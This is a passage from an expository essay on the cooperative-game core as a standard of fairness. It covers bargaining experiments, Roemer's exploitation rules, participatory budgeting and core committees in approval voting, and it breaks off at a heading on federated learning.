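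Other philosophers have argued that vulnerable people contribute more than we tend to notice, and Eriksson reviews several suggestions. Whether an impairment stops someone from working often depends on how other people have designed buildings and jobs, and someone severely disabled in one respect may be exceptionally able in another, as the physicist Stephen Hawking was. People who can't work may still give care or make a society more trusting. Though true and important, these points protect only people whose contribution is worth more to others than its cost. Self-interested contributors would pay for ramps or rehabilitation only if they expected to get their money back. And if someone's share depends on making a provider feel loved, the provider has a frightening amount of power over them.

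*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) distinguishes the claims that mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. A model like Vanderschraaf's is enough to answer the first. Van Schoelandt accepts that there can be no guarantee, so defenders of mutual advantage must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. They can then investigate which conditions make protection more likely.

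This defence is harder to make for the core. When output is transferable and each principal cares only about its own share, someone who adds nothing receives nothing in every core allocation. Protecting that person better would require changing what the contributors want or what they are free to do. If A and B cared enough about D, they might prefer an allocation that gave D 5, but D would then depend on their goodwill.

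Vanderschraaf includes the vulnerable by requiring people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson thinks this adds a moral assumption of the kind Vanderschraaf criticises in other theories, such as the property rights in Gauthier's. The assumption may be reasonable, but contributors who act on it when they could keep more by excluding the vulnerable accept an allocation outside the core.

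## What experiments show about prediction and fairness judgments

Experimenters can test whether the core predicts agreements by letting people bargain for money and checking where they settle. To find out what people consider fair, they need to have someone with no stake in the outcome divide the money instead. Bargaining results are weak evidence of what players consider fair, because a player who accepts a small share may just be bargaining badly.

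### Two workers and two firms

Bolle, Breitmoser and Otto (2011), in *A positive theory of cooperative games*, report an experiment in which 224 people bargained in groups of two workers and two firms. Each worker could join one firm, and the pair split whatever it produced. A player without a partner earned nothing. Each group had ten minutes per game, and players could drop a provisional contract by signing one with the other possible partner. Players earned about €12 on average over six games.

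Game 2 shows how a group can end up outside the core. The strong worker could produce 640 with the strong firm or 520 with the weak one, and the weak worker could produce 280 with either. The most productive arrangement pairs strong with strong and weak with weak, for a total of 920. If both pairs split their output equally, the strong worker gets 320 and the weak firm gets 140. Their combined earnings are 460, but they could make 520 together, so they block the arrangement. To prevent this, the strong worker must earn at least 240 more than the weak one, but equal splits give a difference of only 180.

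In four of the games, one way of pairing up was more productive than the other, and the core could be expressed as a range for the gap between the two workers' wages. The averages below are for groups that chose the more productive pairing.

| Game | Wage gap in the core | Wage gap under equal splits | Average gap, face to face | Average gap, by computer | Average gap, by computer with all outputs shown |
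|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 to 240 | 180 | 168 | 209 | 165 |
| 2 | 240 to 360 | 180 | 179 | 194 | 195 |
| 4 | 240 to 360 | 60 | 164 | 146 | 177 |
| 5 | 180 to 300 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 123 |

Otto and Bolle (2010), in *Small Numbers Matching Markets*, had already analysed the results from 160 of these players. More than 75 percent of the outcomes were unstable, meaning that some worker and firm could both have gained by pairing up. In the four games in the table, 40 percent of the matches belonged to the less productive pairing, which left a group 120 short of the possible 920.

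The core predicted outcomes well only in game 1, where it contained 75 percent of the efficient outcomes. But equal splits lie in the middle of the core in that game, so a much simpler theory would have predicted well too. In the other three games, the core contained no more of the efficient outcomes than would be expected from its size alone. The average gap in game 2 was close to the gap under equal splits. In games 4 and 5, it was roughly half to two-thirds of the way from equal splits to the edge of the core, so the strong players used only some of their bargaining power.

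A later experiment on similar markets found the same dependence on equal splits. *Decentralized Matching with Transfers* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that matching and total output depended on whether an equal split was stable. According to standard core theory, this should make no difference.

Reinhard Selten proposed a weaker test of stability in 1972, now called the equal-division core. A coalition blocks an allocation only if all its members would gain by leaving and sharing its worth equally. In game 2, the strong worker already has 320 under equal splits and would get only 260 from an equal share of 520, so it has no reason to join the weak firm. In games 4 and 5, the strong worker and the strong firm start in different pairs. They could leave together and take 320 each, more than either gets from an equal split with its current partner. Selten's test therefore helps explain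 why players stayed near equal splits in game 2 and moved away from them in games 4 and 5.

### Adding spite and random error

A single outcome outside the core contradicts the theory, because the theory has no room for mistakes. Bolle and colleagues loosened it by adding a random amount to what each player expects from leaving. In a simple two-person bargain, a player who receives x and could get an average of d elsewhere is content with probability

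1 / (1 + exp(λ(d − x))),

where a higher λ means less randomness. If λ is 0.05, a player who gets exactly d is content half the time, one who gets 20 more is content 73 percent of the time, and one who gets 20 less is content 27 percent of the time. Multiplying the two players' probabilities gives the chance that both want to stay. The logit core, as Bolle and colleagues call it, treats each outcome as likely in proportion to this chance. As λ grows, it approaches the ordinary core.

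Otto and Bolle's models also allow players to care about one another's earnings. They call this altruism, but the estimate was negative. In the best-fitting model, a player disliked each unit the partner earned about as much as losing 0.49 of a unit. Otto and Bolle think such spite could explain the inefficient matches, because a player who cares only about being ahead of the partner gains nothing from producing more together. Players whose survey answers suggested spite also made more inefficient matches.

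Bolle and colleagues compared theories using a score that Selten devised. The score is the share of observed outcomes that a theory allows minus the share of all possible outcomes that it allows, so a theory can't score well by allowing almost every outcome. They fitted each theory to four games and tested it on the other two, then repeated this with different games until they had tested it on all six.

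| Theory | Score if players care only about their own earnings | Score with spite or altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Equal-division core | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Roughly equal split within each pair | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The model that fitted best overall included random error, spite, a strong pull towards equal splits and a weak pull from the alternative partner. It predicted outcomes better than ordinary regressions did, but this gives little support to the original prediction. A forecast that companies will settle on a core allocation because no group could do better by leaving relies on the pull from the alternative partner, which mattered least in the model.

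The experiment provides good evidence about stability but very little about fairness. The estimates of spite suggest that the players did not split equally out of fairness, and a standard model of dislike for inequality fitted no better than the simpler one. The players may have used equal division as a rule of thumb, or ended up with equal shares because none of them could get the better of the others. Otto and Bolle did ask players to rate the fairness of each result, but their models of altruism and inequality explained at most 9 percent of the variation in the ratings.

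### One strong player and several weak ones

In games like the one with the licence holder and the two data-centre owners, the core makes a more extreme prediction, that the indispensable player gets everything.

In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), Murnighan and Roth had a monopolist bargain with two weaker players under six sets of rules. The monopolist's earnings depended heavily on the rules and tended to be lower when the players could send messages and when the experimenters announced how each coalition had divided its payoff. A sequel, *Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game* (1978), used seven to twelve players and seven rounds. The monopolist's earnings rose over the rounds and approached the core in most conditions, and the monopolist was especially powerful when the players could not communicate.

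This casts some doubt on the idea that freer talks lead to the core, because communication seems to have helped the weaker players resist. Perhaps it let them agree not to undercut each other, or appeal to the monopolist's conscience. In another three-party game, Milkman and Nöth found that non-binding talk about fairness moved payoffs towards equal division. Communication can also help people find the gains from cooperation. In Otto and Bolle's experiment, 34 percent of matches made face to face were inefficient, compared with 46 percent of those made via computer.

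Freedom to leave an agreement had a clearer benefit in Agranov and Elliott's (2016) matching-market experiment, *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*. Many groups failed to form the most productive pairs, because each agreement removed two players and changed the bargaining position of everyone left. Letting players go back on their agreements made the results significantly more efficient. This supports Edgeworth's picture of people remaking their contracts until nobody can improve on them, although an efficient result can still be outside the core.

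De Clippel and Rozen describe a 2012 study by Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten in which three players repeated the same game 40 times. In each round, a procedure appointed one player to divide the money, and that player always either took the largest share or split the money equally. When the appointee wasn't the strongest player, the division therefore didn't match the core, the Shapley value or any other standard solution. As with Serrano's fixed order of speaking, the procedure may matter more than what each coalition is worth.

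All these studies measure how people bargain for small stakes. A company that stands to lose billions would hire people to calculate what it could get by leaving, which might bring the result closer to the core. The monopolist's earnings rose over seven rounds, which suggests that experience has the same effect. But companies and states also have alliances, reputations and domestic critics to consider, and they rarely know each coalition's worth as exactly as a player with a table of payoffs. It is therefore hard to say whether the laboratory results understate or overstate how close real agreements would come to the core.

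### Bargaining by language models

Experiments with AI players are relevant because principals may one day use AI agents to negotiate over a shared system. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built statistical agent. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, each made up only of people or of one kind of agent. Players knew how much the chips were worth to themselves, but not how much most chips were worth to the others.

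In games with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible total gain and the language models up to 62 percent, but the models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted. People's offers looked fairer but were refused more often. The statistical agents proposed trades that favoured themselves. Many of these trades were rejected, but the agents still gained the most.

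These results measure efficiency and bargaining style. The study doesn't check whether any two players could have done better by trading without the third, so it doesn't test the core. It compares offers with norms of fairness but doesn't include an uninvolved person's judgment of which final division would be fair. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from May 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A useful next experiment would give current models the worth of each coalition and let any group leave.

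### What uninvolved people choose

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked observers to divide money among three recipients after showing them what each pair, and all three together, could earn. No recipient could earn anything alone. Observers received a dollar for each decision, whatever they chose, so they had no financial reason to favour anyone.

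The experiment had three versions. In one, recipients answered quiz questions to win objects, such as a left or right shoe, that had value only when combined with other people's objects. In another, recipients got the same objects at random. In both of these versions, the experimenters paid the recipients according to one randomly chosen decision. The last version described three imaginary musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio, and all amounts were ten times larger. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 observers who divided the money unequally among three identical recipients, which left 274.

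In four of the seven games, the core is a single division that is different from equal shares.

| Worth of pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 | Total | Core | Shapley value | Average choice, quiz | Average choice, musicians (divided by 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 0 | 40 | (40, 0, 0) | (26.7, 6.7, 6.7) | (17.7, 11.4, 10.9) | (21.7, 8.9, 9.4) |
| 40, 40, 20 | 50 | (30, 10, 10) | (23.3, 13.3, 13.3) | (19.1, 15.2, 15.7) | (22.2, 14.1, 13.7) |
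| 80, 60, 40 | 90 | (50, 30, 10) | (40, 30, 20) | (34.0, 29.0, 26.9) | (37.4, 29.6, 23.1) |
| 30, 15, 15 | 30 | (15, 15, 0) | (12.5, 12.5, 5) | (10.5, 11.1, 8.4) | (11.5, 11.6, 6.9) |

The game in the top row is the licence holder's game with a prize of 40. Murnighan and Roth's monopolists moved towards the core with experience, but uninvolved observers gave the indispensable recipient only 44 percent of the money in the quiz version and 54 percent in the musicians version. In this game, the shares people can get by bargaining seem very different from the shares others would choose for them, although the studies used different people and procedures.

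A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value closely describes the average choices. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 in both the quiz and random versions and 0.61 for the musicians. In the four games above, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between equal division and the core. The average observer's division was therefore only about 18 percent of the way from equal division to the core in the quiz and random versions, and 31 percent for the musicians.

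Few individual observers chose the core either. In the 2013 version of the paper, which covers only the quiz, de Clippel and Rozen estimate that 6, 6, 0 and 8.6 percent of choices matched the core in the four games, in the order of the table. Matches were more common in at least one game of the musicians version, where 21 of 85 observers chose exactly (300, 100, 100). A core with only one division is hard to match, but observers also tended to choose outside a much larger core. In another game, the first two recipients could earn 60 together and the third added nothing. Any division that gave the third nothing was in the core, but only 27 to 35 percent of observers chose one. On average, observers gave the third recipient between 16 and 22 percent of the money.

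De Clippel and Rozen find the core morally appealing and write that a division outside it means "robbing some individuals from what they deserve". Most of their observers evidently disagreed, which counts against the claim that people generally consider allocations outside the core unfair. Their choices are weaker evidence about whether people consider core allocations unfair, because someone who chooses (18, 11, 11) might also accept (25, 8, 7), or even (40, 0, 0), if someone else proposed it.

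If the observers' formula also held for A, B and C, the weights from the quiz would give about (43, 32, 25). A and B would then have 75 together, but they could make 81 by leaving. The weights for the musicians would give about (50, 31, 19), almost exactly at the edge of the core. This is only an illustration, because A can produce 36 alone, while no recipient in the experiment could earn anything alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much weight observers would give to what A can produce alone.

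Observers also disagreed more than the averages show. When de Clippel and Rozen sorted them into four types, they classified 38 percent in the quiz version as equal dividers and 5 percent as followers of the Shapley value, with most of the others in between. For the musicians, each of these two groups made up about 20 percent. Even a large majority for one division wouldn't settle which was fair, because a defender of the core could still argue that the observers were too generous with money that other people had the power to earn. The sessions also took place at a single American university, where most people who sign up for experiments are students.

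It made no significant difference whether recipients had won their objects in a quiz or received them at random. Observers may still care how people came by their bargaining power. They didn't know how difficult the quiz was or how the answers determined what each pair could earn, and De Clippel and Rozen suggest that many may therefore have treated the quiz results as random too, in which case people who had clearly earned their position might have received more.

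## The core from an equal or corrected starting point

In de Clippel and Rozen's experiment, the recipients got their bargaining power from a quiz or by chance. Someone who thinks such advantages shouldn't count can keep the blocking test but change what a group may take when it leaves. The core inequalities are still x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, but v(S) now depends on the holdings that a rule assigns to the members of S, not on what they own. The simplest rule gives everyone an equal share.

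### Equal shares and envy

Economists who study fair division often begin with goods that belong to a group as a whole, such as an inheritance. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, surveys the tests they use. With a single good that everyone wants, Thomson's choice is equal division. With several goods, equal division is usually wasteful, because people with different tastes could gain by trading. An allocation meets the equal-division lower bound if nobody would rather have an equal share of every good. It is in the equal-division core if, in addition, no group could do better by taking its per-head share of every good and dividing that among its members. Two people out of three, for example, could leave with two-thirds of everything. (Selten's equal-division core, from the bargaining experiments, is a different idea, because it keeps each coalition's actual worth.)

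Many economists call the lower bound "individual rationality from equal division." Thomson avoids the phrase because it implies that people are entitled to an equal share, which may not be a legitimate assumption.

In 1967, Duncan Foley proposed envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own. Hal Varian later called an allocation fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues point out that Varian saw this as only a minimal requirement, since it depends only on people's preferences and the total amount of goods. One way to reach a fair allocation in this sense is to give everyone an equal share of the goods and let them trade at market prices. Everyone has the same budget, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

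When output is the only good, as it is for A, B and C, equal division is the only efficient and envy-free allocation. The equal-division core, which is the core already calculated for holdings of a third each, is much less strict, since one principal can receive 55.6 and another 11.1.

With two people, the equal-division lower bound normally rules out envy. If one of them preferred the other's bundle to their own, they would usually also prefer half of each bundle, which is an equal share of everything. With three or more people, envy can occur even in the equal-division core. Suppose labs K, L and M share 3 units of chips and 3 of data. A unit of chips is worth 2 to K and 1 to each of L and M, while a unit of data is worth 1 to K and 2 to each of L and M.

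| Lab | Receives | Value to that lab |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2.5 chips | 5 |
| L | 0.5 chips and 1.5 data | 3.5 |
| M | 1.5 data | 3 |

M envies L, because they value the same things and L has more. But M can't get more by leaving, either alone or with someone else. If M left alone with 1 unit of each good, it would have 3, the same as now. M and L could leave with 2 units of each good, worth 6 to them in total, but they already have 6.5. If K left with M, K could get at most 4.5 without making M worse off. Thomson describes such envy as typical of the equal-division core when there are more than two people. It disappears in economies with enough exact copies of each participant, but three principals who share one AI system can't count on that.

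Vind and Varian extended the comparison to groups. A group has grounds to envy another if it could make its members better off by dividing among them what the other received, adjusted for any difference in size. M has grounds to envy L, since a group can have just one member. In very large economies, the efficient allocations that pass this stricter test are exactly those that result from equal shares and market trade. These allocations also make up the equal-division core, so the two approaches to fairness agree in such economies when everyone starts with equal shares.

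Hervés-Beloso and colleagues suggest a different repair that leaves unequal holdings in place. Their envy-free core contains the ordinary core allocations in which nobody envies a person who started with the same goods. In an example they adapt from earlier work, three people with identical tastes start with (0, 8), (4, 0) and (4, 0) of two goods and end up with (5.5, 5.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). The envy-free core excludes this allocation because the third person envies the second, who started with the same goods. If those two had started with 4.1 and 3.9 of the first good, the same allocation would be allowed, even though the second person would still end up with 50 percent more than the third. The equal-division core excludes the allocation in both cases, because the second and third people would each prefer an equal share of about 2.7 of each good.

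### Roemer's rules for leaving

The economist John Roemer used the blocking test to explain why people disagree about exploitation. As Roemer (1982) puts it in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, a group S is exploited if there is a hypothetical alternative in which S would be better off and everyone else would be worse off. If S′ stands for everyone outside S, the two conditions are

x(S) < v(S) and x(S′) > v(S′).

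Here v(S) is what coalition S would have after leaving under a stated rule. It may be what an observer thinks S is entitled to, even if nobody is offering S that option.

The condition on S′ ensures that someone gains at the expense of S. Suppose a badly run consortium paid A, B and C only 5 each and wasted the rest. With a third of the chips, C could do better alone, but A and B could also do better without C, so C would be harmed by waste rather than exploited. If a division uses up the whole output, and splitting up never increases the total, any gain to S must be a loss to the others. The allocations without exploitation are then exactly the core of the game that the rule defines. Roemer put this more briefly in an article published the same year: "A blocking coalition is an exploited coalition" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation*).

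Roemer distinguishes three main rules:

- Under the feudal rule, a group leaves with its own property and skills, free of any forced labour or dues.
- Under the capitalist rule, it leaves with its own skills and a per-head share of all transferable property, such as land and machines.
- Under the socialist rule, it leaves with a per-head share of both transferable property and skills.

Each rule is named after the kind of society whose characteristic inequality it is meant to detect. Suppose two people together produce 20 units of food, and one ends up with 14 and the other with 6. The table shows what the poorer person could have under each rule if they left.

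| Why the poorer person has only 6 | Feudal rule | Capitalist rule | Socialist rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns half the land, but the poorer one owes the other forced labour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The richer one owns all the land and hires the other | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Each owns half the land, but the richer one is a more skilled farmer | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The serf in the top row is exploited under all three rules. The hired worker is exploited under the capitalist and socialist rules, and the less skilled farmer only under the socialist rule. The food is split 14 to 6 in every case, so the rules differ in which causes of inequality they treat as acceptable.

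An economist might say that a competitive market exploits no one because everyone gains from trade. Roemer agrees that this is true under the feudal rule, which corresponds to the ordinary core. A Marxist who calls the wage workers in that market exploited is applying the capitalist rule. The economist and the Marxist can agree on every fact about the market and still disagree about who is entitled to the machines.

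They may also disagree about the facts. Suppose employers have a rare talent for organising production, and workers would earn less without it even with an equal share of the machines. Then the workers are not exploited under the capitalist rule either. A could similarly defend its share by arguing that B and C lack the engineers to run a third of the chips each. An engineer could check that claim, since it is about how much B and C could produce.

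### The per-head rule applied to the three principals

The capitalist rule gives each principal a third of the chips, as if they had all started with equal amounts. For the division (60, 30, 10), its results differ from those under actual ownership.

| Group | Receives | Could produce with its own chips | Could produce with a per-head share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 11.1 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 11.1 |
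| C | 10 | 1 | 11.1 |
| A and B | 90 | 81 | 44.4 |
| A and C | 70 | 49 | 44.4 |
| B and C | 40 | 16 | 44.4 |

No group would gain by leaving with the chips it owns. If a leaving group instead took a per-head share of all the chips, C would gain by leaving alone or with B, and those left behind would lose in both cases. The allocation is therefore stable under actual ownership but exploitative under the per-head rule. Equal division is stable only under the per-head rule.

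B's position is ambiguous because B is exploited together with C but not alone. Roemer handles such cases by finding the smallest exploited groups, those that contain no smaller exploited group. Here C is the only one, and A is the only smallest exploiting group, so B is classed as neutral. Roemer then asks which group would form if people could claim what the rule assigns to them. B would side with C, because B and C would gain a total of 4.4 by leaving together, while C would gain only 1.1 by leaving alone.

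The per-head rule is a way to judge how the principals divide the joint output, and it doesn't imply that C should leave. If C left with a third of the chips, total output would fall from 100 to 55.6. A and B would lose 45.6, while C would gain only 1.1.

Roemer looks for exploited groups because large-scale production may benefit individuals so much that none would do better alone. Suppose ten principals share an output of 100, with five receiving 15.2 each and the other five 4.8 each. A poorer principal that left with a tenth of the chips would produce only 1. But if all five left together with half the chips, they would produce 25, which is more than the 24 they now receive. Any other group would lose by leaving. Roemer makes the same point about serfs who depended on a lord for military protection, since a large enough group could have organised its own defence even though one serf could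 not.

The test can also be weak. In this example, nobody would be exploited under the per-head rule even if the five poorer principals received 5 each and the others 15 each.

Some allocations pass under both actual ownership and the per-head rule. One is (50, 35, 15), which could be a sensible compromise if A, B and C can't agree on who should own the chips. But no such compromise would exist if A held 60 percent of the chips, B 40 percent and C none, because C would have to receive nothing under actual ownership and at least 11.1 under the per-head rule.

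### Effort and past investment

One objection to equal shares is that A may have more chips because it worked or saved more. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues raise a similar objection to envy-freeness, arguing that ignoring people's contributions could weaken their motivation and encourage free-riding.

Roemer considered giving each group a share of property proportional to its labour. Suppose A, B and C had done 40, 40 and 20 percent of the work. B and C could then leave with 60 percent of the chips and produce 36, which is less than the 40 they receive. No other group would gain by leaving either, so (60, 30, 10) would not be exploitative.

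Roemer preferred per-head shares because he thought people are entitled to their wages but not to a larger share of the means of production bought with those wages. A talented entrepreneur who saves and later lives on investments is therefore an exploiter, even if the whole fortune came from skill and frugality, while a highly paid technician who spends everything is not. Roemer counts this as an advantage of the definition, but it is hard to accept when two people have earned the same salary and one has saved more of it, because the rule would let the spender leave with half the machines that the saver bought.

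Roemer admits that there is no formal reason to prefer per-head shares. The best reason offered is that socialist societies historically seemed to be aiming for this distribution. But a society can aim for an unjust distribution, so this doesn't show that per-head shares are fair.

The objection also has a practical version, which concerns incentives. Suppose A had expected to lose its extra chips and had therefore bought only half as many. The three principals would have 70 percent of their present computing power. C could then produce only 5.4 with a third of the chips, and B and C together could produce 21.8, so both would be worse off than they are now. Roemer calls exploitation socially necessary when trying to end it would change incentives so much that the exploited people would lose. But the full group could still produce 49 with the smaller stock of chips, and an equal share of that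 would give C 16.3, more than its present 10. Even a large effect on investment therefore doesn't automatically justify A's holdings.

Roemer doesn't treat social necessity as a moral defence. As Roemer reads Rawls, an inequality is just if the worst-off would be worse off without it. But Roemer wants to allow that early capitalism could have been necessary for economic progress and still unjust.

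### Unequal needs

Even the socialist rule ignores needs. Suppose two people have 10 units of food each, but one must spend 4 on medicine, leaving 6. A per-head share of land and skills would not help, because both already have that. Roemer proposes a further rule, under which people also leave with an average share of everyone's needs. Each person would then spend 2 on medicine and have 8 left. The ill person would gain and the other would lose, so Roemer calls the original division needs exploitation.

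These differences matter for D, who needs 5 to survive and contributes nothing. Suppose D joins A, B and C but can't operate any chips. Under the capitalist rule, D could leave with a quarter of the chips but would produce nothing with them, and an allocation that gave D nothing could still be in the core. Under the socialist rule, D would also get a share of the others' skills and could produce 6.25 alone, so every core allocation would give D at least that much. That is enough for D to survive, but the guarantee doesn't depend on need and would still be 6.25 if D needed 20.

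Roemer's two conditions also have the disturbing implication that someone who needs very costly care can count as exploiting everyone else in the society that supports them. The others might be better off leaving with their per-head share of property, and the person who needs care would be worse off, which is enough to meet the conditions. Roemer avoids this conclusion by adding that exploiters must dominate the people they exploit, but he leaves dominance undefined. The addition surely gives the right answer about the person receiving care, but it makes the withdrawal rule depend on a separate judgment about power.

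### Who chooses the starting point

A has good reason to prefer a rule based on actual ownership, while C has good reason to prefer per-head shares. If they bargain over the rule, A can use its chips to influence the result, which defeats the purpose of an equal start. They could ask an arbitrator, but the arbitrator would need a reason to prefer one rule.

They would also have to decide who counts as a head, as would anyone using a voting rule based on numbers. Suppose A splits into two companies, each with 30 percent of the chips and 30 of the output. There are now four principals, so a per-head share is a quarter. C could produce only 6.25 alone, and B and C could produce only 25 together, so neither C nor the pair would gain by leaving, and neither would any other group. The exploitation has disappeared, although C still receives 10 and the original owners of A still receive 60. One could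 instead count the people each principal represents, but it isn't obvious whether a company represents its shareholders, its staff or its customers.

Many defenders of existing property would reject equal shares altogether. On Nozick's historical view, a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly or got it from someone who was entitled to it and transferred it voluntarily. Suppose A, B and C each had a third of the chips, and B and C sold some of theirs to A at a price they were happy with. The per-head rule would let B and C leave with the chips they had sold and keep A's money, which seems unfair to A.

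This is a strong defence of fair purchases, but it depends on how the chips were acquired. Nozick accepted that past injustices may need to be put right. If A had stolen a third of its chips from C, the corrected holdings would be 40, 30 and 30 percent, and a defender of historical title should use those. The division (60, 30, 10) would still be in the core. C could produce only 9 alone, less than the 10 it receives, and B and C could produce only 36 together, less than the 40 they receive. So returning the chips would not guarantee C a larger share of the output, and C might also be owed compensation for the theft.

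We can't use stability to decide which of these starting points is right. Roemer suggests that a sensible rule should leave open the possibility of no exploitation. But in the computing example, every way of assigning the chips passes this test, because the core is never empty. Actual ownership, equal shares, shares based on labour and holdings corrected for theft each have their own stable divisions. To choose between them, we need an argument about what people are entitled to. Roemer (1985) reached a similar conclusion in *Should Marxists Be Interested in Exploitation?*, calling the question of when a distribution of assets is unjust "the central question" for Marxist political philosophy.

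## Core-based fairness in machine learning and voting

Researchers in voting theory and machine learning often use "core" to name a fairness standard. They keep the blocking test, but as with Roemer's withdrawal rules, a group's power to block comes from a rule rather than from what the group owns. The rule usually assigns each group a share in proportion to its size, so a tenth of the people can object with a tenth of the budget, the seats or the vetoes, even if they own nothing.

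### Public budgets

In participatory budgeting, a city lets residents vote on how to spend part of its budget. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, argue that the core captures fairness in these decisions. With n residents and a budget of B, an allocation is in the core if no group S could spend (|S|/n)B in a way that every member prefers.

Suppose ten residents have 100 to divide between a park and a library. Seven care only about the park and three only about the library, and each group wants as much as possible spent on its project. If the city funded projects in order of popularity, the park would get everything. The core rules this out because the three library supporters could object and spend their proportional share of the budget, 30, on the library. The seven park supporters could likewise spend 70 on the park, so the only core allocation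 is 70 for the park and 30 for the library. An even split is best for the worst-off resident, but it is outside the core because it gives the park only 50, less than its supporters could spend on it.

Groups can pool their shares. Suppose half the residents value each unit spent on the park at 0.6, the other half value each unit spent on the library at 0.6, and everyone values each unit spent on street lighting at 0.4. Splitting the money evenly between the park and the library gives everyone 30. Spending it all on lighting gives everyone 40, and this is in the core because neither half could get more than 30 by spending its own 50.

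None of this is a prediction that anyone will leave. If the city spent all 100 on the park, the library supporters couldn't withdraw 30 from the treasury, and the city could repeat the decision every year. The objection rests on the moral premise that each resident has a claim to an equal part of the public money. This premise plays the same role as A's ownership of its chips in the original computing example.

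Fain and colleagues find core allocations using the Lindahl equilibrium, an idea from the economist Erik Lindahl. Each resident gets an imaginary budget of B/n and a personal price for each project. In equilibrium, every resident would choose the same allocation at their own prices, and the residents' prices for each funded project add up to its cost. In the first example, each park supporter pays 1/7 for a unit of park spending, so a budget of 10 buys 70 units. Each library supporter pays 1/3 for a unit of library spending, so the same budget buys 30.

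Foley proved that a Lindahl equilibrium is in the core. If all members of a group prefer another allocation, buying it at their own prices would take more than the group's share. Their prices for a project add up to at most its cost, so the group can't afford that allocation.

This is nearly the same argument that puts competitive allocations in the core of an exchange economy. There, traders' budgets depend on what they owned at the start, whereas here everyone has a budget of B/n. Fain and colleagues call the personal prices "purely hypothetical" because nobody pays them.

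The result also depends on residents answering honestly. Suppose nine of the ten care only about the park, while the tenth values each unit of park spending at 1/3 and each unit of library spending at 2/3. The Lindahl equilibrium spends everything on the park, which gives the tenth resident a value of 33.3. By pretending to care only about the library, that resident can shift 10 units of spending there and raise this value to 36.7. Fain and colleagues describe this kind of free-riding and design a randomised method that limits it in large groups.

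Equal shares can also be wrong because they ignore needs, as Roemer's per-head shares of property do. Suppose a city has 100 residents and a budget of 100, and one resident needs a wheelchair ramp that costs 5. The other 99 residents want only a bigger park. They can block the ramp because their shares add up to 99, and building it would leave only 95 for the park.

### Committees

Voting theorists apply the same idea to committees, whose seats can't be divided. In approval voting, each voter lists the candidates they approve of and prefers a committee with more of them. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, explain the core by giving every voter one dollar. With n voters and k seats, each candidate costs n/k dollars. A group S blocks a committee if there is a set of candidates T that it can afford,

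|S| ≥ (n/k)|T|,

and every member of S approves of more candidates in T than on the committee.

*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six voters and three seats, so each candidate costs two dollars.

| Voters | Candidates they approve of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| 6 | 4 and 5 |

The committee of candidates 1, 3 and 5 is not in the core, because voters 2 to 5 together have four dollars, which is enough for candidates 2 and 5. With those two candidates, voters 2 and 3 would go from no approved candidates to one, and voters 4 and 5 from one to two. The committee of candidates 2, 4 and 5 is in the core.

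If the first committee won, those four voters couldn't set up a rival committee with two seats. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) instead describes a blocking group as having "a justified complaint of underrepresentation". The complaint is justified if every voter is entitled to an equal share of the committee, which is a natural assumption in a democratic election.

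Theorists had wondered since 2017 whether every election has a core committee. Dominik Peters proved in 2025 that one exists whenever there are at most eight seats or at most fifteen candidates, and Goel and colleagues proved it for up to eight voters. In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every election has one. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and the proof checker Lean has verified the existence theorem.

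Their proof also uses imaginary payments. Each voter splits a dollar between the winners they approve of and a reserve, which must be at least as large as any single payment. No winner may receive more than n/k, and the supporters of any losing candidate must have less than n/k in combined reserves.

If such payments exist, the committee is in the core. Suppose every member of a group S prefers T. For each candidate in T that a member approves of, count the member's payment if the candidate is a winner, and the member's reserve if not. The member approves of more candidates in T than on the committee, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, so these amounts add up to at least one dollar. The group's total is therefore at least |S|. But each winner in T accounts for at most n/k of the total, and each loser for less than n/k. T must contain at least one loser, so the total is below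 (n/k)|T|. Therefore |S| is also below (n/k)|T|, and S can't afford T.

To show that some committee has payments like these, Becker and colleagues define a score that is higher when voters spread their dollars more evenly, and choose the committee and payments with the highest score. If a losing candidate's supporters had n/k dollars or more in reserve, swapping that candidate onto the committee would raise the score, which is impossible.

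The result means that at least one possible committee always meets the core's standard of fairness in these elections, unlike in the three-player majority game, where no division met it.

The other half of the normative reading, that everything in the core is fair, is still doubtful. Goel and colleagues consider two voters filling two seats. One approves of candidates 1 and 2, the other of candidates 1 and 3. The committee of candidates 1 and 2 is in the core, although the first voter gets two approved candidates and the second only one. The second voter's budget of one dollar buys only one candidate, so that voter cannot do better alone. Goel and colleagues think it would be fairer to keep candidate 1 and give candidates 2 and 3 half a seat each, if seats could be divided.

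### Core-stable federated learning

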